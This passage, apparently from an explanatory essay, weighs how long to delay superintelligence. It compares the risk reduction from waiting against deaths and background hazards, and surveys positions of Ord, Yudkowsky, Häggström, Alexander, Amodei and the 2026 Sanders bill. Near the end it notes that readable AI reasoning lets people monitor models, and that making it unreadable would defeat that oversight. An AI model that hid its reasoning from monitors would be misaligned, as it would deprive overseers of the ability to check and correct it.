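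Ord acknowledges this problem and adds that many developers might gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it was lifted. He proposes restricting chipmaking equipment as well, since only a handful of companies make the crucial machines. He also thinks a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest. That would reduce evasion but also make the halt more likely to become permanent.

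Slowing only AI leaves other technologies advancing. If the background hazard starts at 0.1% a year but doubles every decade, for example because engineering a pathogen keeps getting easier, the best delay falls from 30 years to about 18. But a halt could also slow the growth of that hazard, since the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk suggests that more capable AI would make human-caused epidemics more likely.

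### How real positions differ

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. But a very high starting risk doesn't by itself justify a permanent ban. With an illustrative starting risk of 99%, which is not their figure, the deployment rule gives a wait of 46 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 240 years if it falls by 1%. To favour a permanent ban over a long delay, one also has to doubt that safety research will ever succeed. If the risk stays at 99%, the ban is better as long as a stagnant future is worth more than a hundredth as much as success.

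Ord also wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but he prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks humanity has not yet established that creating superintelligence would be safe or legitimate.

The distinction matters most if safety research progresses more slowly than expected. Suppose governments agree to a 30-year pause because they expect the risk to fall by 10% a year, but it falls by only 1%. The pause would end with the risk still at about 15%. Under the deployment rule, they should keep waiting until it reached 9%, and a moratorium would let them do so without negotiating a new agreement. But a moratorium would also raise the chance that the halt never ended, even if the technology became safe.

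In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for counting only people who are alive today. That choice is the main reason Bostrom's model gives a wait of 8 months here instead of 30 years. Häggström also objects that the model measures people's welfare and mostly leaves out their other preferences. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

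Even for people alive today, a wait of 8 months is probably too short. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, but he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The real death rate among people alive today starts low and rises as they age, and the best launch date depends on how many would die during the next year of waiting. Using 0.8% in his formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because the people waiting would be getting older.

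Häggström also demands that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a condition on who may make the choice, so no estimate of the risk could satisfy it.

The blogger Scott Alexander differs from the others mainly in how bad he expects a future without AI to be. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He also thought that, without AI, there was more than a 50% chance that humanity would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" (in economic and political decline) within a century. He considered synthetic biology the most likely cause of extinction in that case.

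If that 50% were all extinction, spread evenly over the century, the background hazard would be about 0.7% a year. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years. Part of the 50% is decline that people might survive and reverse, so the hazard on his view is probably lower. He also expected most of these problems to take a few generations to become critical, which makes the next few decades safer than the century's average. His pessimism is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause. He himself wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much risk of collapse. Someone who thinks regulation would hold back only this field, while the rest of life kept improving, would value a future without superintelligence more and be more willing to accept a ban.

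In late 2026 Alexander set out what he thought careful companies should do if the world fails to agree on a halt. According to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about safety. If neither is possible, he thinks those companies should build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before the others catch up.

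Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to an openly nationalistic race, since each side accelerates because it believes it is the good one. The fallback also works only if the lead is long enough for useful safety research and the company actually stops to do it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company unilaterally stop its capability research, move staff to safety and existing products, and resume if its competitors don't follow. This limits what it loses if nobody else stops. Irving recognises that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

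Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay than Ord does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. In the terms of the example, he thinks the rate of safety progress used to be close to zero and is now high.

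He doesn't say how high the risk is. If it starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, two years lower it only to about 16%. It would have to halve each year to reach 5% in two years. Even then, with a background hazard of 0.1%, the deployment rule would favour waiting several more years. A short delay is attractive because of competition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

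### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

No real government has the power that the example assumes, and the proposals nearest to adoption involve much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggests instead that the law require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment.

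Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day rule by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, even a three-month delay would lower it only from 20% to about 19.5%.

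In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and both the House and Senate versions were in committee. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and its rules were in place, so its length would depend on administrative progress and not directly on how far the risk had fallen.

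Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if the bill passed, an American law could not stop developers in other countries, so the risk of evasion would remain.

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, although no written statement recorded this. Trump still opposes any regulation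 that would "control or stifle" the technology. When Amodei called for a slower pace, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his call as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### Changing the trade-off

So far the governments have treated the rate of safety progress and the background hazard as fixed and looked for the best launch date. They could also try to change both. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

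The table starts from the version of the example in which the background hazard is 1% a year and launching now has an 80% chance of success.

| Yearly safety progress | Yearly background hazard | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 20% | 1% | 7 years | 89% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 14 years | 89% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 11 years | 93% |

Choosing the best launch date raises the chance of success by four percentage points. Either doubling the rate of safety progress or halving the background hazard then adds nearly five more. The two improvements add the same amount because, for a given starting risk, the final chance of success depends only on the ratio of the rate of safety progress to the background hazard. But faster safety progress allows an earlier launch, which matters to anyone who counts the people who die during the wait.

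Vaccines and better detection of new pathogens would lower the background hazard, and research into how AI systems work would speed up safety progress. Christiano's proposal is also a form of differential development. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms and concentrate on security and alignment until both are good enough for that progress to resume.

During a slowdown of this kind, people could keep using today's AI models and finding new applications for them, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. She thinks these models alone could transform science and medicine. If she is right, people would lose less by waiting, and humanity would have a better chance of flourishing even if superintelligence never came.

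Some research makes the trade-off worse. Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in words, so people have a way to monitor them. Ord thinks developing a method that made this reasoning unreadable but gave AI a meaningful advantage could be among the most harmful research ever done. He hopes moral norms would discourage such work, as he thinks they have discouraged human cloning. Norms could help where inspectors can't see what a laboratory is doing, but a single developer who ignored the norms could still publish the method.

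It is also hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably would prevent some accidents, but it would make AI more useful to a dictator and more profitable for a company that wants to launch early.
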